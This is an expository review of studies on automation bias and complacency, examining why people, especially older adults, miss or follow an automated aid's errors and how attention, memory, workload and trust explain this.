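That is plausible, but experts doing familiar tasks both care more about the answer than crowdworkers do and find it easier to check. Most of the studies that found the bias also asked people to predict an outcome, which is harder to verify than a fact in front of them. Paying crowdworkers much more for accuracy would show whether they had been holding back effort. If they still missed errors that experts catch, lack of knowledge would be the likelier cause. The radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions on mammograms were experts doing something close to their own job, so expertise and a familiar task are not enough to prevent these errors.

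## Older adults: why they miss signals when working with automation

Even healthy people in their late sixties and seventies generally process information more slowly than students and can hold less of it in mind. If they miss more of an automated aid's mistakes, they may be relying on the aid instead of watching it, as the attentional theory implies. Or they may be watching it carefully but having more trouble seeing, remembering or combining the information they need.

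Researchers often assume that older people rely too much on automation, and *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a study of trust in automated cars, describes this as a general tendency. It suggests that limited working memory makes errors harder to identify. It also mentions opinion surveys in which older adults were more negative about self-driving cars than younger adults, so any over-reliance doesn't simply come from liking the technology.

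### Gauges and workload

In the original gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed many failures only when they had other work to do. If that work takes more of an older person's attention, older people should miss more failures than younger people, and the difference should grow as tasks are added.

Vincenzi and Mouloua (1998), in *Monitoring automation failures*, had 24 adults do the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges. Performance on the gauges differed significantly with age. Ho, Kiff and colleagues, in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, report that the younger and older groups both detected failures poorly when the automation was highly reliable, and that the older group did worse.

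Two earlier experiments with fewer tasks found no such difference. Hardy and colleagues (1995) gave people two of the tasks, and Vincenzi and colleagues (1996) gave them one or two. From these results and one other experiment, Ho and colleagues conclude that older people rely more on automation than younger people only when workload is high.

That fits the attentional theory, but the conclusion comes from comparing separate experiments, and the one that found an age difference on the gauges had very few participants. The earlier experiments could also have missed a real difference. Vincenzi and Mouloua's older participants rated their workload no higher than the younger ones did, which counts against overload as the explanation. However, people may rate a task against what they are used to, so equal ratings don't prove an equal load.

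Even if workload is the cause, older people don't necessarily rely on the automation more. Suppose tracking and fuel management take an older person four seconds out of every five and a younger person three. The older person then has one second in five for the gauges and the younger person has two, so the older person will miss more faults even if both distrust the automation equally. It would help to test the same people on the gauges without automation. If the older group still missed more faults, by about the same margin, the automation wouldn't be responsible for the difference.

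In *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on how people respond to an aid's misses and false alarms, younger and older participants differed in how much they relied on the aid but not in how much they trusted it. The thesis attributes the difference in reliance to perceived workload. Ho and colleagues, however, describe two experiments in which older drivers trusted a traffic-information system more than younger drivers did. The evidence on trust is mixed, and trust in a particular aid may have little to do with age itself.

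### Dispatching taxis

Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, varied workload within a single experiment. The analysis covered 43 students and 40 older adults, whose average age was about 72. On each trial, they had to find the taxi and customer closest together on a map while watching for a particular radio call sign. The map showed three taxis and three customers under low workload (9 possible pairs) and six of each under high workload (36 pairs).

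Every participant worked with three aids in turn. One listed the distance for every pair in no useful order, another suggested the three closest pairs, and the third suggested only the closest pair. Each aid was wrong on 10 of every 50 trials. The table shows how often people chose the correct pair under low workload, with both age groups combined.

| Aid | When the aid was right | When the aid was wrong |
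|---|---|---|
| All distances | 69% | 73% |
| Three closest pairs | 78% | 75% |
| Closest pair only | 88% | 64% |

Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The more of a decision an aid takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it hurts when it is wrong. Textor expected the effect to be stronger in older people, but age made no detectable difference. The effect appeared only under low workload, whereas the gauge experiments suggest that high workload should make people depend more on automation.

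The two groups were equally accurate, but older people had up to 20 seconds for each trial and younger people had 13. The older group took longer and may have needed the extra time to do as well. Everyone has the same amount of time to catch an engine fault, so the same two groups might have differed in how well they spotted faults on the gauges.

Textor inferred reliance from accuracy and had no record of whether people compared a suggestion with the map. People also made many mistakes without bad advice. They chose the wrong pair on 31% of trials when the list of distances was right, and on 27% when it was wrong. Someone who chose the wrong pair after a bad suggestion might therefore have copied it, or might have ignored it and misjudged the map.

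### Older people who monitored more and made more errors

An experiment by Ho, summarised by Ho and colleagues, is harder to explain by inattention. Younger and older people followed a simulated course of medicines, with a computer that told them what to take, when and how much. Sometimes the computer failed to announce a dose, and sometimes it gave the wrong amount. Older people missed more of the unannounced doses (omission errors) and took more of the wrong amounts (commission errors). They often made these errors even when the computer was right only 67.5% of the time.

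Yet the older participants tended to monitor the automation more than the younger ones. Ho concluded that poor allocation of attention couldn't be the whole explanation. This evidence is more direct than Textor's because it concerns monitoring as well as errors. It still doesn't establish that the older group monitored adequately, because a person could read the computer's instruction repeatedly without comparing it with the prescription.

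Ho and colleagues explain the extra monitoring with an earlier theory from John Senders, who studied how operators watch instruments. An operator looks at a value, remembers it for a while, and has to look again once the memory fades. Suppose a younger person can remember a dose for a minute and an older person for 20 seconds. The older person would have to look three times as often to know as much. If something else occupied both for 40 seconds right after they looked, only the younger one would still know the dose. Looking more often can therefore be a sign that a person is retaining less.

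According to Ho and colleagues, poor memory could cause errors in two further ways. A person who doesn't remember the right dose has nothing to compare the computer's instruction with. If they look it up, that extra task adds to the workload the computer was supposed to reduce.

In 2003, the technology company Honeywell installed a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of eleven older people for a field trial. One woman took a medicine about half an hour early, one minute before the system would have counted it, so it later reminded her to take it. She knew the reminder was wrong because she remembered taking the medicine. Someone who had forgotten would have had no reason to doubt the reminder and might have taken a second dose, even if they read it attentively.

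Most people in the trial kept checking the system's reports every day for months, although nobody required them to. They don't seem to have neglected the reports, but these were about their own daily lives and probably more interesting to them than an engine gauge would have been.

Besides memory, inexperience with computers could explain the errors in Ho's experiment. Ho and colleagues point out that older people may have used computers less and have less idea of how computers go wrong. A lack of confidence could have the same effect, because people who doubt their ability to manage the medicines have more reason to defer to the computer.

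### Learning which machine goes wrong

Older people may also learn less from an aid's past performance. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanford and Maule in which people had to find out which of three machines had developed a fault. One machine produced 60% of the faults, another 30% and the third 10%. With experience, younger people came to check the most faulty machine first, but older people did not.

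The cost of this is easy to calculate if a person checks one machine at a time until they find the fault:

most faulty machine first: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 checks on average

random order: 2 checks on average

Someone who hasn't learned the pattern needs a third more checks to find the same faults. If time is short, they will miss some because they have the wrong expectations about where to look, even though they are attentive and may be working harder than anyone else. The finding could also explain why the older people in Ho's experiment kept following a computer that was wrong about a third of the time, if they never formed a clear idea of how often it failed.

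### Does poor working memory cause over-reliance?

If limited working memory makes people rely too much on an aid, those with the poorest working memory should do worst when the aid is wrong. An aid that leaves more mental work to the user should also widen the gap between younger and older people.

In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Leidheiser (2016) tested this with a military version of the taxi task. Forty students and 42 people with an average age of 70 had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid, with one aid that listed the distances for all nine pairs and another that listed only the three closest pairs. Both aids were wrong on a fifth of the trials. In a separate test of working memory, participants solved simple sums while remembering a series of letters. The students averaged 38 out of 75 and the older people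 23.

Despite this large difference in memory, the two groups were about equally accurate.

| Aid | Younger, aid right | Younger, aid wrong | Older, aid right | Older, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine distances | 63% | 40% | 62% | 39% |
| Three closest pairs | 80% | 44% | 73% | 44% |

A person who depends heavily on an aid should do well when it is right and badly when it is wrong. With the three closest pairs, accuracy was 36 percentage points lower for the students and 29 points lower for the older adults when the aid was wrong than when it was right. If anything, the students depended on the aid more, but the difference wasn't significant. The older adults scored higher on a questionnaire about their readiness to rely on automation, but their behavior didn't show greater reliance.

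People also did not slow down when the aid was wrong, unlike the life-support operators who caught a wrong diagnosis. With the three closest pairs, the students took an average of 4.9 seconds whether the aid was right or wrong, and the older people took 9.6 seconds when it was right and 9.7 when it was wrong. This might mean that most people, young or old, never noticed a conflict between the list and the grid. But an average over many trials could hide a few long pauses, and Leidheiser, like Textor, had no eye tracker or click log to show whether people had looked at the relevant part of the grid.

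The older group again had a longer time limit, 20 seconds to the students' 10. The results therefore show that older people with poorer memories needn't depend more on an aid if they have enough time, but memory may still matter when time is short.

Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, report closely related results for older people alone. Leidheiser is a co-author and the two experiments may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. An aid that did more of the work helped the older people more when it was right, but didn't harm them more when it was wrong. Those with better memories did better when the aid was right, but everyone did poorly when it was wrong.

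This is nearly the opposite of what the memory explanation predicts. A good memory should be most useful when the aid is wrong, because people then have to find the answer themselves. One possible reason is that the memory test measured how well people could use the aid. To find the shortest of nine distances in an unsorted list, a person has to remember the shortest so far while reading the next. If the list is wrong, someone who is good at this will still find the wrong pair. They can avoid the error only by going back to the grid, and a good memory doesn't necessarily prompt them to do that.

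Alternatively, the task may have been so hard without a correct aid that memory couldn't make much difference. A comparison with people who had no aid would separate these explanations. If good memory helped those people, something about having a wrong aid must have cancelled that benefit.

The two Clemson University theses differ on whether memory matters among older people or among students. Leidheiser found that memory predicted accuracy among older people but not among students. Among older people, it explained 18% of the variation with the full list and 11% with the three closest pairs. Textor found modest correlations of about 0.3 among students in some conditions, and none among older people. With 40 people in a group, an experiment has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so both patterns could easily be luck.

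Pak and colleagues recommend that designers make it clear to older users whether the automation is correct, and help them recover when it isn't. This advice fits their results better than choosing users with good memories, because good memory gave no protection when the aid failed.

### Older people can concentrate

The evidence suggests that older people's minds wander less than younger people's during a long and boring task. This counts against a simpler attentional explanation that the points above don't rule out, which is that older people miss signals because their minds wander more.

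Robison, Diede and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, tested 60 students and 62 healthy older adults for about half an hour. In each of 160 trials, a row of zeros appeared on a screen and, after an unpredictable delay of 2 to 10 seconds, began to count up like a stopwatch. Participants had to press a key as soon as the count began. Thirty of the trials ended with a question about what the participant had been thinking about.

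The older people reacted slightly more slowly than the students overall, but only the students slowed down as the session went on. The older people also reported fewer thoughts unrelated to the task, more motivation and more alertness, even though they found the task more demanding. Pupils widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker showed that the older people's pupils widened more in response to the counter, though they reached their peak later. This response did not shrink over time.

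Robison and colleagues found that motivation and the other differences in how people felt about the task did not completely account for the older group's steadier performance. A student who takes part for course credit, for example, may care less than a retired volunteer.

The test was very different from work in a cockpit. The counter was in the middle of the screen, with nothing to search for, no similar-looking harmless events and no other task. A person could do very well on it and still have trouble dividing their attention between a joystick, two fuel tanks and four gauges. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that older people miss signals because their attention drifts, but not against the idea that doing several tasks at once overloads them.

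Earlier experiments with harder signals gave mixed results. Robison and colleagues cite two, from 1989 and 1993, in which older people were worse than younger people at telling signals from non-signals throughout, but their performance declined no faster. In another, from 1996, older people were better at telling them apart and their performance declined less. Growing complacency should produce a difference that widens with time, so a disadvantage that is constant from the start is more likely to come from difficulty perceiving the signals.

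### Checking twice

Older people also seem keen to check what they have found. In *Checking it Twice*, Mitzner, Touron and colleagues (2010) tracked people's eyes while they decided whether a pair of words appeared together in a table of six pairs. The words changed places on every trial, so people had to search the table each time. The researchers counted a double check when someone looked at the relevant words in the table and then looked back at the pair they were trying to match.

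Older people double-checked substantially more than younger people and took longer, about 2.7 seconds compared with 1.9. Both groups were right 96% of the time. When the researchers told everyone to put speed before accuracy, the difference in double-checking disappeared, and accuracy fell to 78% in the younger group and 89% in the older group.

The analysis included only 11 younger and 8 older people, who worked without an automated aid. People who double-check an answer they found themselves may not double-check one from a computer. Still, the results make it hard to describe older people as generally reluctant to check. They also suggest why workload could matter in the gauge experiments, since checking takes extra time and may be the first thing people drop when time is short.

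Mitzner and colleagues consider whether the double checks make up for poor working memory, as Senders's theory would suggest. They also mention that people may look back because they take in less at each glance. In that case, an eye tracker would record more monitoring because each look was less useful.

### Seeing less in each glance

The useful field of view, the area around the point of gaze from which a person can take in information without moving their eyes, tends to shrink with age. Veiel, Storandt and Abrams (2006), in *Visual search for change in older adults*, tracked people's eyes as they looked for changes in simple displays. Older people took longer to detect the changes, by more than the general slowing of mental processing would predict. The researchers attribute much of the difference to a narrower useful field of view and greater caution.

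A simple calculation shows how a narrower field could lead to missed signals. Suppose that a younger person can cover a display in 12 glances and an older person, who takes in less each time, needs 20. Both make three glances a second and have five seconds to find a signal that could be anywhere:

younger person: 12 / 3 = 4 seconds to cover the whole display

older person: 5 × 3 = 15 glances in the time available, or 15 / 20 = 75% of the display

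A quarter of the display would go unchecked, even though the older person searched as fast as possible and never looked away. A click log or gaze map would show an incomplete check, which looks exactly like complacency, although nothing in the example involves automation or trust. Ten seconds would be enough for both people to finish. This fits the Clemson experiments, where older people had more time and the age groups were equally accurate.

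Veiel and colleagues found that processing speed and three measures of eye movement together explained 85% of the variation in how long people took to detect a change. Once they took these four measures into account, age had no further effect. But the eye movements were part of the search being timed, so the result doesn't mean they found 85% of the causes. Someone who looks at more places before finding the change will usually take longer, whatever their reason for doing so. The result shows that the age difference lies in how quickly people process information and how they move their eyes, but it doesn't settle whether narrow vision, caution or something else made them search that way.

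Caution and a narrow field of view would also need different remedies. Someone who has spotted the change but keeps checking could learn to respond sooner, as Mitzner's participants did when the researchers asked them to hurry. Someone who can't see the change without looking directly at it needs a smaller or less cluttered display.

### Looking at a knife without recognising it

A person can look straight at a target and still not recognise it. Radiologists sometimes miss abnormalities this way. Looking in more places doesn't prevent this kind of miss.

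McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual skills in airport-security screening*, tracked people's eyes as they searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives. Over five sessions, people became faster and better at telling whether a bag held a knife. They became better at telling entirely because they recognised knives better once they had looked at them, not because they scanned more effectively. When the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives, performance got worse again.

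Recognition is thus a separate skill from searching, and it improves with experience of particular objects. The experiment did not compare age groups, so it can't show that older people are worse at recognising what they look at. If they are, telling them to monitor more closely won't help much, because they would still fail to recognise targets they had looked at. The results on unfamiliar knives also suggest that a lack of practice could be mistaken for an effect of age. A fair comparison would need younger and older people with equal experience of the objects.

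### An aid that helped only the young

In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) gave a simulated luggage-screening task to 45 younger and 45 older adults. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that flagged 90% of the bags with a target and 25% of the bags without one. The aid improved sensitivity only for the younger adults. McCarley and colleagues take this as a sign that the older adults made too little use of the aid's recommendations, whereas the usual complaint is that people rely on automation too much.

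An aid can improve sensitivity without helping anyone see better. Take an imaginary screener who, working alone, reports 70% of the bags with a weapon and 20% of the bags without one. The formula for sensitivity gives:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) ≈ 0.52 + 0.84 ≈ 1.4

With the aid, she sensibly requires less evidence before reporting a flagged bag and more before reporting any other. She now reports 85% of the flagged bags that contain a weapon and 37% of the flagged bags that don't. For the bags the aid has not flagged, the figures are 40% and 5%. Her sensitivity within each set of bags is still about 1.4. Over all the bags, however, it has gone up:

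bags with a weapon: 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 40% = 80.5% reported

bags without a weapon: 0.25 × 37% + 0.75 × 5% = 13% reported

d′ = z(0.805) − z(0.13) ≈ 0.86 + 1.13 ≈ 2.0

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She could have done about as well by copying the aid on every bag, since its own sensitivity is also about 2:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.25) ≈ 1.28 + 0.67 ≈ 2.0

If the older people had followed the aid blindly, their sensitivity should have risen to about 2, unless it was already that high without the aid. The lack of improvement is evidence against blind reliance. They may instead have given the aid little weight, or followed it on only some bags without choosing the right ones.

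Sensitivity doesn't show whether the aid changed people's willingness to report a weapon. Suppose our screener reacts to all the alarms by becoming more suspicious of every bag, including those the aid hasn't flagged. She now reports 80% of the bags with a weapon and 30% of those without. Her sensitivity is still 1.4, but her response criterion has fallen from about 0.16 to −0.16. A count of the weapons she found would make the aid look helpful, although she has only exchanged some misses for false alarms. Conversely, older people might miss more targets than younger people only because they want to be surer before reporting one.

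### What the aid's alarms were worth

Whether it was a mistake to give the aid little weight depends on how often its alarms were right, and therefore on how common the targets were. Assume that 200 of every 1,000 bags contain a target:

| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives an alarm | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Aid is silent | 20 | 600 | 620 |

alarms that are right: 180 / 380 ≈ 47%

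silences that hide a target: 20 / 620 ≈ 3%

More than half of the alarms would be false, so a screener would have good reason to doubt them. But an alarm would still raise the chance of a target from 20% to 47%, and no alarm would lower it to 3%. A screener who ignored the aid would lose useful information, particularly about which bags need less attention. Trusting the aid when it gave no alarm would be fairly safe for any one bag, but a tenth of the targets would get through if nobody looked further.

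The proportion of correct decisions would be a poor guide to the aid's value. The aid would classify about 780 of the 1,000 bags correctly, but someone who called every bag safe without looking would get about 800 right. Real weapons are also much rarer than one bag in five. If one bag in 1,000 contained a target, only about one alarm in 280 would be correct, and most screeners would soon learn to expect false alarms.

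False alarms may make people too reluctant to use an aid. In *Type of automation failure*, false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. This doesn't readily explain the difference between the age groups, because older and younger people in the luggage experiment had similar opinions of the aid's reliability but evidently acted on them differently.

Showing people the aid's recommendation before rather than after the X-ray also made little difference in either age group. If the recommendation mainly caused people to stop searching early, the timing should have mattered more. However, the researchers inferred how people used the aid from their decisions, not from how much of each bag they searched.

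Younger people don't make perfect use of such aids either. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* cites recent experiments in which people with an aid fell well short of the best sensitivity they could have achieved. The older screeners may show an extreme form of a common tendency to prefer one's own judgement.

Older people seem to have used an aid too little in the luggage experiment but followed one too much in Ho's medication experiment. This may be because the luggage screeners always had the X-ray in front of them and could form their own opinion, whereas people taking medicines had to remember the right dose or go and find it. Older people might defer to a computer mainly when they have nothing to check its advice against. Repeating the medication task with the full prescription always on the screen could test this. If the older group's extra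 errors disappeared, poor memory would be the likely cause. If they remained, the older people would be misreading the prescription, overlooking it or trusting the computer more.

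## Whether looking without noticing counts as a failure of attention

Someone who reads the right line of a prescription and still takes the wrong dose has looked, but may not have paid attention. If attention means looking at information and opening it, inattention explains six of the 11 errors in the second life-support experiment. If it includes covert attention, inattention may also explain the four made by operators who opened every reading but couldn't correctly report what they saw.

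Manzey and colleagues take the wider view, attributing the "vast majority" of the errors to a withdrawal of attention, which can lead operators either to check incompletely or to check everything but take little in. On the narrower view, the same results refute the theory as a general account.

### The case for counting covert attention

Research on inattentional blindness supports the wider view. In the best-known experiment, viewers counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Someone with nothing to count would easily see the gorilla. The experimenters directed the viewers' attention by giving them a task, so they didn't have to infer inattention from the missed gorilla.

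Trained people also miss things that matter to their work. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard. *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (2017) gives drivers who "obliviously follow flawed GPS instructions" as a real-world example of the same phenomenon.

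The comparison with automation is limited because the gorilla had nothing to do with counting passes, whereas a life-support operator opened the nitrogen reading to find out whether it was normal. Misreading it is more like miscounting the passes than missing the gorilla. The research shows that people can fail to notice what is in front of them because their attention is elsewhere, but it doesn't show that this happened to the four operators.

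It is also less clear than it used to be that people in these experiments see nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran online experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at the same time as the cross, and about 29% of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When the researchers asked these people which side the line had been on, 64% chose correctly, compared with the 50% they would have got by guessing. If some of them knew the side and the rest guessed, the proportion who knew is easy to work out:

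known + (1 − known) / 2 = 0.636, so known ≈ 27%

It's also possible that most of them had a faint impression of the line. Either way, as a group they had seen more than they reported.

People were also cautious about saying that they had noticed something. In another of the experiments, 71% reported something unusual when there was an extra object, and 7% did when there wasn't. This gives a response criterion of about 0.45, where a value above zero means a bias towards saying no. Nartker and colleagues argue that inattention may degrade what people see without eliminating it.

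An operator with only a vague impression of a low reading might likewise hesitate to challenge an aid that has been right 20 times in a row. Inattention would have weakened the evidence, and a high criterion would have kept the operator from challenging the aid on weak evidence. However, the cross was on the screen for a fifth of a second, while the operators could look at each reading for up to 10 seconds.

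### The case against

The wider view can easily become circular. Suppose a researcher says an operator missed a low reading because she wasn't attending to it, but the only evidence of her inattention is that she missed it. No result could then count against the theory, because an operator who made an error would be called inattentive whether or not she had looked.

People miss what they look at for many other reasons. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six such failures. A person may see something but forget it, lack the confidence to report it, or fail to notice it. Vision may also fail because the image is too degraded to recognise, the brain processes it without conscious experience, or the brain doesn't process it at all. Inattention can contribute to some of these failures, but so can clutter, poor eyesight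 and having a lot to remember.

Calling everything inattention also encourages the wrong remedies. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) criticise the habit of blaming complacency and prescribing more training. They describe how a more sensitive cancer-detection tool could make readers miss cancers even if the readers were no less careful. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks. Working out why each mark is there takes time and effort, so a reader may not finish searching the rest of the image. Telling this reader to trust the tool less wouldn't give them more time, even though they did fail to look at part of the image.

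Covert inattention causes errors, and it would be odd for a theory of attention to exclude it. But researchers who use it to explain a particular error need some evidence of it besides the error itself. Even with covert inattention included, the theory doesn't explain every mistake. A driver who recognises an obstacle and wrongly expects the car to brake has both looked at the obstacle and noticed it, but has mispredicted what the car will do.

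### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations of a commission error make different predictions, although no single measurement separates them all.

| Explanation | Gaze | Time on contradictory information | Immediate recall | Effect of a more visible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | Doesn't reach it | None | Can't report it | Fewer errors if people look at it |
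| Attention elsewhere | Reaches it | Same as usual | Blank, or a guess | Fewer errors if it attracts attention |
| Misread because of expectation | Reaches it | Same as usual | Expected value, reported with confidence | Fewer errors if it is hard to misread |
| Seen but not understood | Reaches it | Same or longer | Right value, wrong meaning | Little change |
| Understood but discounted | Reaches it, perhaps repeatedly | Longer | Right value and meaning | Little change |

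Inattention and expectation are the hardest explanations to tell apart because they predict the same gaze and timing. Asking operators what they remember may not separate them either. The life-support operators who wrongly reported a normal nitrogen flow could have misread the flow or inferred it from the diagnosis.

Experimenters could separate the two by asking operators about a detail that the diagnosis doesn't predict, such as whether another line on the same graph was rising or falling. Operators who were concentrating but misread the flow should do better on that question than those whose minds were elsewhere. Experimenters could also give a random half of the operators extra mental work during the check. If covert inattention causes these errors, the extra work should produce more of them even when people open the same readings for the same length of time. But extra work could also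 make people rely more on what they expect, so the experiment would need a group with no diagnosis to create an expectation.

If operators still missed a contradictory reading after it was brightly coloured, the result wouldn't rule out inattention, because what people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. In *Transient Signals and Inattentional Blindness in a Multi-object Tracking Task*, Palmer, Yamani and colleagues (2018) had 120 people count the changes of direction made by one set of moving objects while ignoring others. An unexpected cross then travelled across the screen. People noticed it more often when its brightness matched that of the objects they were following.

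### What eye tracking and recall tests cannot show

Mumaw and Billman describe a series of steps from looking at information to being aware of it, understanding it, predicting what will happen and acting. An eye tracker records only the first step. A pilot can look at the altimeter while thinking about a holiday or trying to understand a complicated radio message. In the Spanair 5022 accident, a visual check did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off.

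Eye tracking can also make people seem less attentive than they are. Pilots can pick up a rapid change in airspeed from the edge of their vision, without looking directly at the display. Not looking is therefore good evidence that someone didn't read a small label, but weaker evidence that they didn't notice a large scale moving.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the best sign that a pilot noticed and understood. But a wrong action doesn't show which step failed, and a pilot can do the right thing without fully understanding why. They recommend combining gaze data with other evidence, including what pilots say as they work and how well they understand the system.

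Recall tests have the opposite weakness, because a person can see something properly and then forget it. Nartker and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study of people deciding whether to pull out at a junction. Drivers sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at, more often when they had made more head movements since looking at it. They may have seen the motorcycle and forgotten it while checking the rest of the road. In that case, the extra checking contributed to the error, and anyone relying on a recall test would wrongly conclude that the drivers had looked without seeing.

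Asking sooner reduces the problem, but people learn from the question what to watch for. An experimenter can surprise each person only once, which is one reason the evidence from the life-support simulation comes from so few people.

### An attempt to measure covert attention

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tried a method that relies on neither gaze nor recall. By "healthy distrust" they mean a wariness that helps people notice when an AI might be wrong. They thought this wariness might show in covert attention, with wrongly classified images attracting more attention than correctly classified ones.

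In their main experiment, 51 students learned to sort simple shapes into two types. They then saw pairs of shapes with a classification that they were to imagine an AI had made. Each shape briefly blinked, and the students reported which had blinked first before judging whether the classification was right. People register a blink sooner in a place they are attending to. From thousands of such answers, the researchers estimated how many blinks a person could process per second in total (the capacity, C) and what share of this went to each shape (the weight, w):

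processing speed for one shape = C × w

When one shape was correctly classified and the other wasn't, each received half of the attention. Total capacity was slightly lower when both classifications were wrong, at 106 per second compared with 112 when both were right, but the range of plausible differences included zero. A calculation from the researchers' model shows how little this would matter. Suppose that attention is evenly split and the second blink comes 17 thousandths of a second after the first. The chance of registering the first blink before the second one starts is:

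both classifications right: 1 − e^(−56 × 0.0167) ≈ 61%

both classifications wrong: 1 − e^(−53 × 0.0167) ≈ 59%

The drop in capacity was also unrelated to how well people judged the classifications. Peters and colleagues conclude that visual attention is of limited use as a sign of healthy distrust.

An earlier experiment with 32 students and no AI classifications produced a clearer result, but it was the opposite of what the researchers expected. When an easy shape appeared next to a difficult one, the students gave the difficult one only about 45% of their attention. The difficult shapes were red and the easy ones blue, so colour may have contributed. If difficulty was the reason, people may pay less attention to the things that most need checking.

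These results don't show that people fail to notice an AI's mistakes. The students had to judge every classification, so they couldn't rely on the AI and stop checking. They also knew there was no real AI, and only those who had sorted the shapes well during practice could take part. The blinks came nearly two seconds after the shapes appeared, by which time a student might already have spotted an error and moved on. The method would be more informative in a task where people could accept the aid's answer without checking. If covert attention to a reading fell as people came to rely on the aid, and fell furthest in those who later missed an error, that would provide the independent evidence the wider attentional theory lacks.

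### Weak and strong automation bias

Whether people failed to pay attention also affects how much they are to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias, the failure to consult contrary evidence, with negligence. Someone whose job is to check, and who could have checked, ought to have known better. They make an exception for people whose workload leaves no reasonable opportunity to check.

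Strong automation bias, in which a person knowingly overrides that evidence, involves a different fault. In one example from Jovchevski and colleagues, a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges, knows that the patient has a history of smoking, and judges the nodule suspicious, but discharges the patient because the system has classed the nodule as benign. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that organisations keep a human in such decisions so that somebody weighs the facts of the case. The system's usual accuracy is a reason to trust it, but doesn't explain away the evidence about this patient.

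People sometimes act against their own firm judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that supposedly came from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already used the evidence to reach a conclusion, so a failure to look can't explain why they acted against it.

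An operator who opens every reading but misses the contradiction fits neither category, like the driver who looks at a no-entry sign without seeing it. Jovchevski and colleagues sometimes define strong bias as following the aid despite "attending to" the evidence, which could include this operator if attending only means looking. But they criticize strong bias because people defer to the machine over what they know, and this operator didn't know that the readings contradicted the machine.

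The operator may still have been careless. Mumaw and Billman cite research suggesting that pilots can suppress mind-wandering when they expect a short, important period of monitoring. If the operator could have concentrated for the few seconds a check takes and didn't bother, that is a kind of negligence. If he was concentrating and the aid's diagnosis led him to misread the value, it would be harder to blame him, but a click log isn't enough to tell which happened.

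Another hard case is a mammogram reader who sees a faint shadow and waits for the computer's marks before deciding. One result is that the reader wants stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient when the computer has made no mark, which Alberdi and colleagues call a raised diagnostic threshold. The reader looked at the evidence and noticed the shadow, but never reached a judgement for the computer to override.

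### When following the aid is reasonable

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it is much better than people at a task they can't check in a reasonable time. It can also be rational when people have checked and disagree with it. Suppose that there are two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the aid's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability p, then when they disagree:

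chance that the aid is right = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

Take an aid that is right 95% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time should usually give way to it, but one who is reading a clear gauge and is right 99% of the time should not:

p = 0.80: 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 83%

p = 0.99: 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 16%

The same decision to follow the aid is thus sensible for the first person and biased for the second.

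An aid's reliability should be judged by its record on similar cases, not its overall average. The loan officer's scoring system, for example, has little data on applicants like the one he is judging. If the system is right about only 60% of such applicants and the officer is right about 80%, the chance that the system is right when they disagree falls to 27%.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that someone trusted the aid too much. In disagreements with the aid, the person in the first calculation would be wrong 17% of the time if they followed it, and more often if they ignored it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose judging trust by whether people's decisions are correct, but this requires many decisions. In the pathology experiment, experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's in 67 of 560 consultations, and were right to do so in 29 and wrong in 38. The experts may have trusted the AI too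 much in those cases, but a split this uneven could easily be due to chance.

The 83% in the calculation is a reason to believe the aid, but whether to follow its recommendation also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A radiologist could reasonably believe that the system is probably right about a nodule and still order another scan, because an unnecessary scan does much less harm than an untreated cancer.

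People also follow aids that they don't particularly trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many doubted that risk-assessment tools could reliably predict future behaviour, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Those decisions alone might look like automation bias, but neither inattention nor overtrust would explain them.
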